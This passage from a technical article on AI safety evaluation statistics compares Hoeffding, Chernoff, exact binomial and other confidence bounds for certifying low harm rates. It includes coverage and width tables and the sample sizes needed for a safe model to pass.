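When no harm occurs, switching from Hoeffding's test to the exact test reduces the data needed by a factor of about 1/(2τ), whatever the error level. This factor is 10 when the limit τ is 5%, 50 when it is 1% and 500 when it is 0.1%.

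*Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes a test of whether a system's probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below 0.052%. With the Chernoff bound, the test needed fewer than 10,000 samples. With Hoeffding's bound, it would need about 5.5 million at δ = 0.05, even if no answer were ridiculous.

The choice of bound can also change what a result on an existing benchmark proves. Kaur notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough to support a limit of 1% if no answer is harmful and the prompts count as independent. The exact upper bound for such a result is 0.57%. Hoeffding's is 5.4%, which is too high to support even a limit of 5%.

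For very small δ, the normal width is no longer the right standard of comparison. Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimality Theory of Confidence Intervals of the Mean*, studied what happens when the sample grows while δ shrinks towards zero:

- If the sample grows more slowly than ln(1/δ), the width of every interval tends to the whole range of possible means, so the data say nothing.
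- If it grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), the relative entropy determines the smallest possible width, and bounds based on relative entropy reach it.
- If it grows faster, the width of a good interval shrinks to zero.

The result assumes that the ends of an interval settle at fixed values, and it extends to one-sided bounds. For yes-or-no harm, the benchmark is then the Chernoff bound. Hoeffding's test needs KL(q, τ) / (2(τ − q)²) times as much data as the Chernoff bound, where q is the observed rate of harm and τ is the limit. With a 5% limit, it needs 10.3 times as much data if the observed rate is zero and 6.7 times as much if the rate is 2%. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also showed that a gambler can match both benchmarks by dividing the initial wealth between GE-betting and a mixture of constant stakes.

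Savings of this size also occur outside safety tests. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies statistical model checking, which estimates a system's transition probabilities from simulated runs. Most earlier tools used Hoeffding's inequality for each transition. Tighter bounds, together with knowledge of the system's structure, cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. Part of that reduction comes from assigning less of δ to some transitions, so it does not measure the effect of the bounds alone.

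### Nine intervals compared

In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Louis Abraham compared nine two-sided intervals with a nominal coverage of 95%. The data take the values 0, 1/2 and 1, which could stand for no harm, partial harm and complete harm. With 30 observations there are only 496 possible sets of counts, so a computer can add up their exact probabilities. Abraham did this for 3,321 evenly spaced combinations of probabilities for the three values. The table gives the lowest coverage among these combinations and the average width, for samples of 5, 10 and 30.

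| Interval | Lowest coverage: 5 | 10 | 30 | Mean width: 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 99.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
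| Student's t | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.237 |
| Profile likelihood | 44.6% | 47.7% | 49.3% | 0.474 | 0.377 | 0.236 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.490 | 0.377 | 0.234 |

The first five intervals have a guarantee, and Gaffke's is the shortest of them at all three sample sizes. The betting interval's 94.6% is consistent with its guarantee. Abraham averaged over eight random orders of the data, because that interval depends on the order, and computed it on a grid, which introduces small errors. With 5 or 10 observations, the empirical Bernstein interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it carries no information. Abraham found the same pattern when the three values were 0, 0.1 and 1, and when there were five values.

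With 30 observations, Student's t interval is only 6% narrower than Gaffke's, yet its coverage falls as low as 31%. The grid's spacing determines this minimum. Probabilities on the grid change in steps of 1/80, so the most lopsided combinations that still have some variance give one value a probability of 79/80. All 30 observations then equal that value 69% of the time, and the t interval shrinks to a point that misses the mean. A finer grid would include rarer outcomes and push the lowest coverage closer to zero.

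The Bayesian interval's 0% coverage is less alarming for a safety test. It occurs, for example, when harm never happens, because the true mean is then zero and the interval always starts slightly above zero. The interval's upper end is still above the true mean.

On real data, no single sample size makes an approximate interval reliable. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* examined 24 imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for outlining and 19 for classification. A reliable interval required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on factors such as the performance measure and how it was averaged.

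### From width to sample size

If an interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, we can divide its width by that of a narrower interval and square the result to find how many times as much data it needs to match the narrower one. To match Gaffke's interval at 30 observations, by this rule, Hoeffding's needs about 3.1 times as much data, Anderson's 2.5 times and the betting interval 1.5 times.

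The table confirms the first figure, since Hoeffding's interval is 0.470 wide with 30 observations and Gaffke's is 0.472 wide with 10.

The rule requires only the wider method's interval to shrink as 1/√m, because we enlarge only that method's sample. Hoeffding's margin shrinks at exactly this rate, except where the end of the range cuts off the interval. The empirical Bernstein interval shrinks faster in small samples, where its 1/m term dominates. Squaring its width ratio at 30 observations gives an estimate that it needs ten times as much data as Gaffke's, but in the running example, with no harm, it needs only three times as much.

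Abraham's widths also understate how much data a safety test can save. They are averages over all combinations of the three probabilities, and the average variance is about 0.12, half the largest possible. At a harm rate of 5%, the variance is only 0.0475, so the saving over Hoeffding's bound is larger.

### The probability that a safe model passes

A developer cares less about the width of a bound than about whether a safe model will pass. Let c be the largest number of harms the test allows in m observations. A model with a true harm rate r then passes with probability

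Pr(K ≤ c), where K is binomial with m trials and rate r.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the exact test to plan how much data to collect. The formula needs only a guess at r, so a developer can evaluate it before the safety test. With 600 observations, Hoeffding's test allows no harms and the exact test allows 20. With 1,665 observations, Hoeffding's test allows 33 and the exact test allows 68.

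| True harm rate | Hoeffding, 600 | Exact, 600 | Hoeffding, 1,665 | Exact, 1,665 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.0005% | 98.9% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | below 0.0001% | 73% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| 4% | below 0.0001% | 24% | below 0.01% | 60% |

If a model's harm rate is 2%, the exact test passes it almost every time with 600 observations, while Hoeffding's test passes it about half the time with nearly three times as many. If the harm rate is 1%, the choice of bound no longer matters once there are 1,665 observations.

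A smaller δ lowers the chance of passing, most of all for a test that was already marginal. With 600 observations, the exact test allows 17 harms at δ = 0.01 and 14 at δ = 0.001, so the model with a 2% harm rate passes 94% and 77% of the time, respectively. With 1,665 observations, lowering δ to 0.01 cuts that model's chance of passing Hoeffding's test from 53% to 1.5%.

Priye and colleagues applied the formula to systems that act only when a prediction looks reliable, with a separate error limit for each group of cases. With one group, a limit of 10%, a true error rate of 5% and δ = 0.05, the exact test needs 179 observations for an 80% chance of passing. If 50 groups share δ equally, each needs 450 observations, and if 500 groups share it, each needs 600. Raising the true error rate to 9% has a much larger effect than adding groups, since each of the 50 groups then needs 13,407 observations.

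The groups do not have to share δ equally. When more of it went to groups close to passing, a guarantee covered 3.8 percentage points more of the cases on average if the true rates were known, and 1.1 points more if the method had to estimate them.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) shows how often a Hoeffding test fails because the difference being tested is too small. The paper studies how language-model agents recover from failures and uses Hoeffding's inequality to certify which action has the highest success rate. In controlled tests where the best action led by 40 percentage points, the method certified it 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per action and 97.9% of the time with 128. With a lead of 6 points, the method certified the best action less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action. It never certified a wrong action.

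Hoeffding's bound is a large part of the problem here. At δ = 0.05, its margin for 512 runs is 5.4 points for each action, so the two margins add up to 10.8 points, well over a lead of 6 points. For a single comparison, a bound on the difference with the width of a normal approximation would have a margin of at most 5.1 points, which is smaller than that lead.

### When the true margin is the bottleneck

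For a model close to the limit, even the best bound needs a lot of data. The next table shows roughly how many observations a model needs to pass the 5% limit nine times out of ten.

| True harm rate | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,200 | 311 |
| 3% | 5,200 | 830 |
| 4% | 21,800 | 3,700 |

For a developer who wants a 90% chance of passing, a tighter bound reduces the data needed by a factor of 6 to 7, compared with 8 to 11 for a fixed observed rate. The saving is smaller because the developer also needs data to protect against an unlucky sample, in which a safe model shows more harm than usual, and a tighter bound does not reduce this extra data.

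No other guaranteed test would improve much on the exact test. For independent yes-or-no data with a common harm rate, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that a test based on the count of harms passes safe models at least as often as any other test with the same false-pass probability. The exact test falls short of this optimum only because counts are whole numbers.

A developer whose model causes harm in 4% of cases can reduce the data needed from 21,800 observations to 3,700 by switching from Hoeffding's bound to the exact test. Lowering the model's true harm rate to 2% would reduce it to 311 observations, about 12 times fewer.
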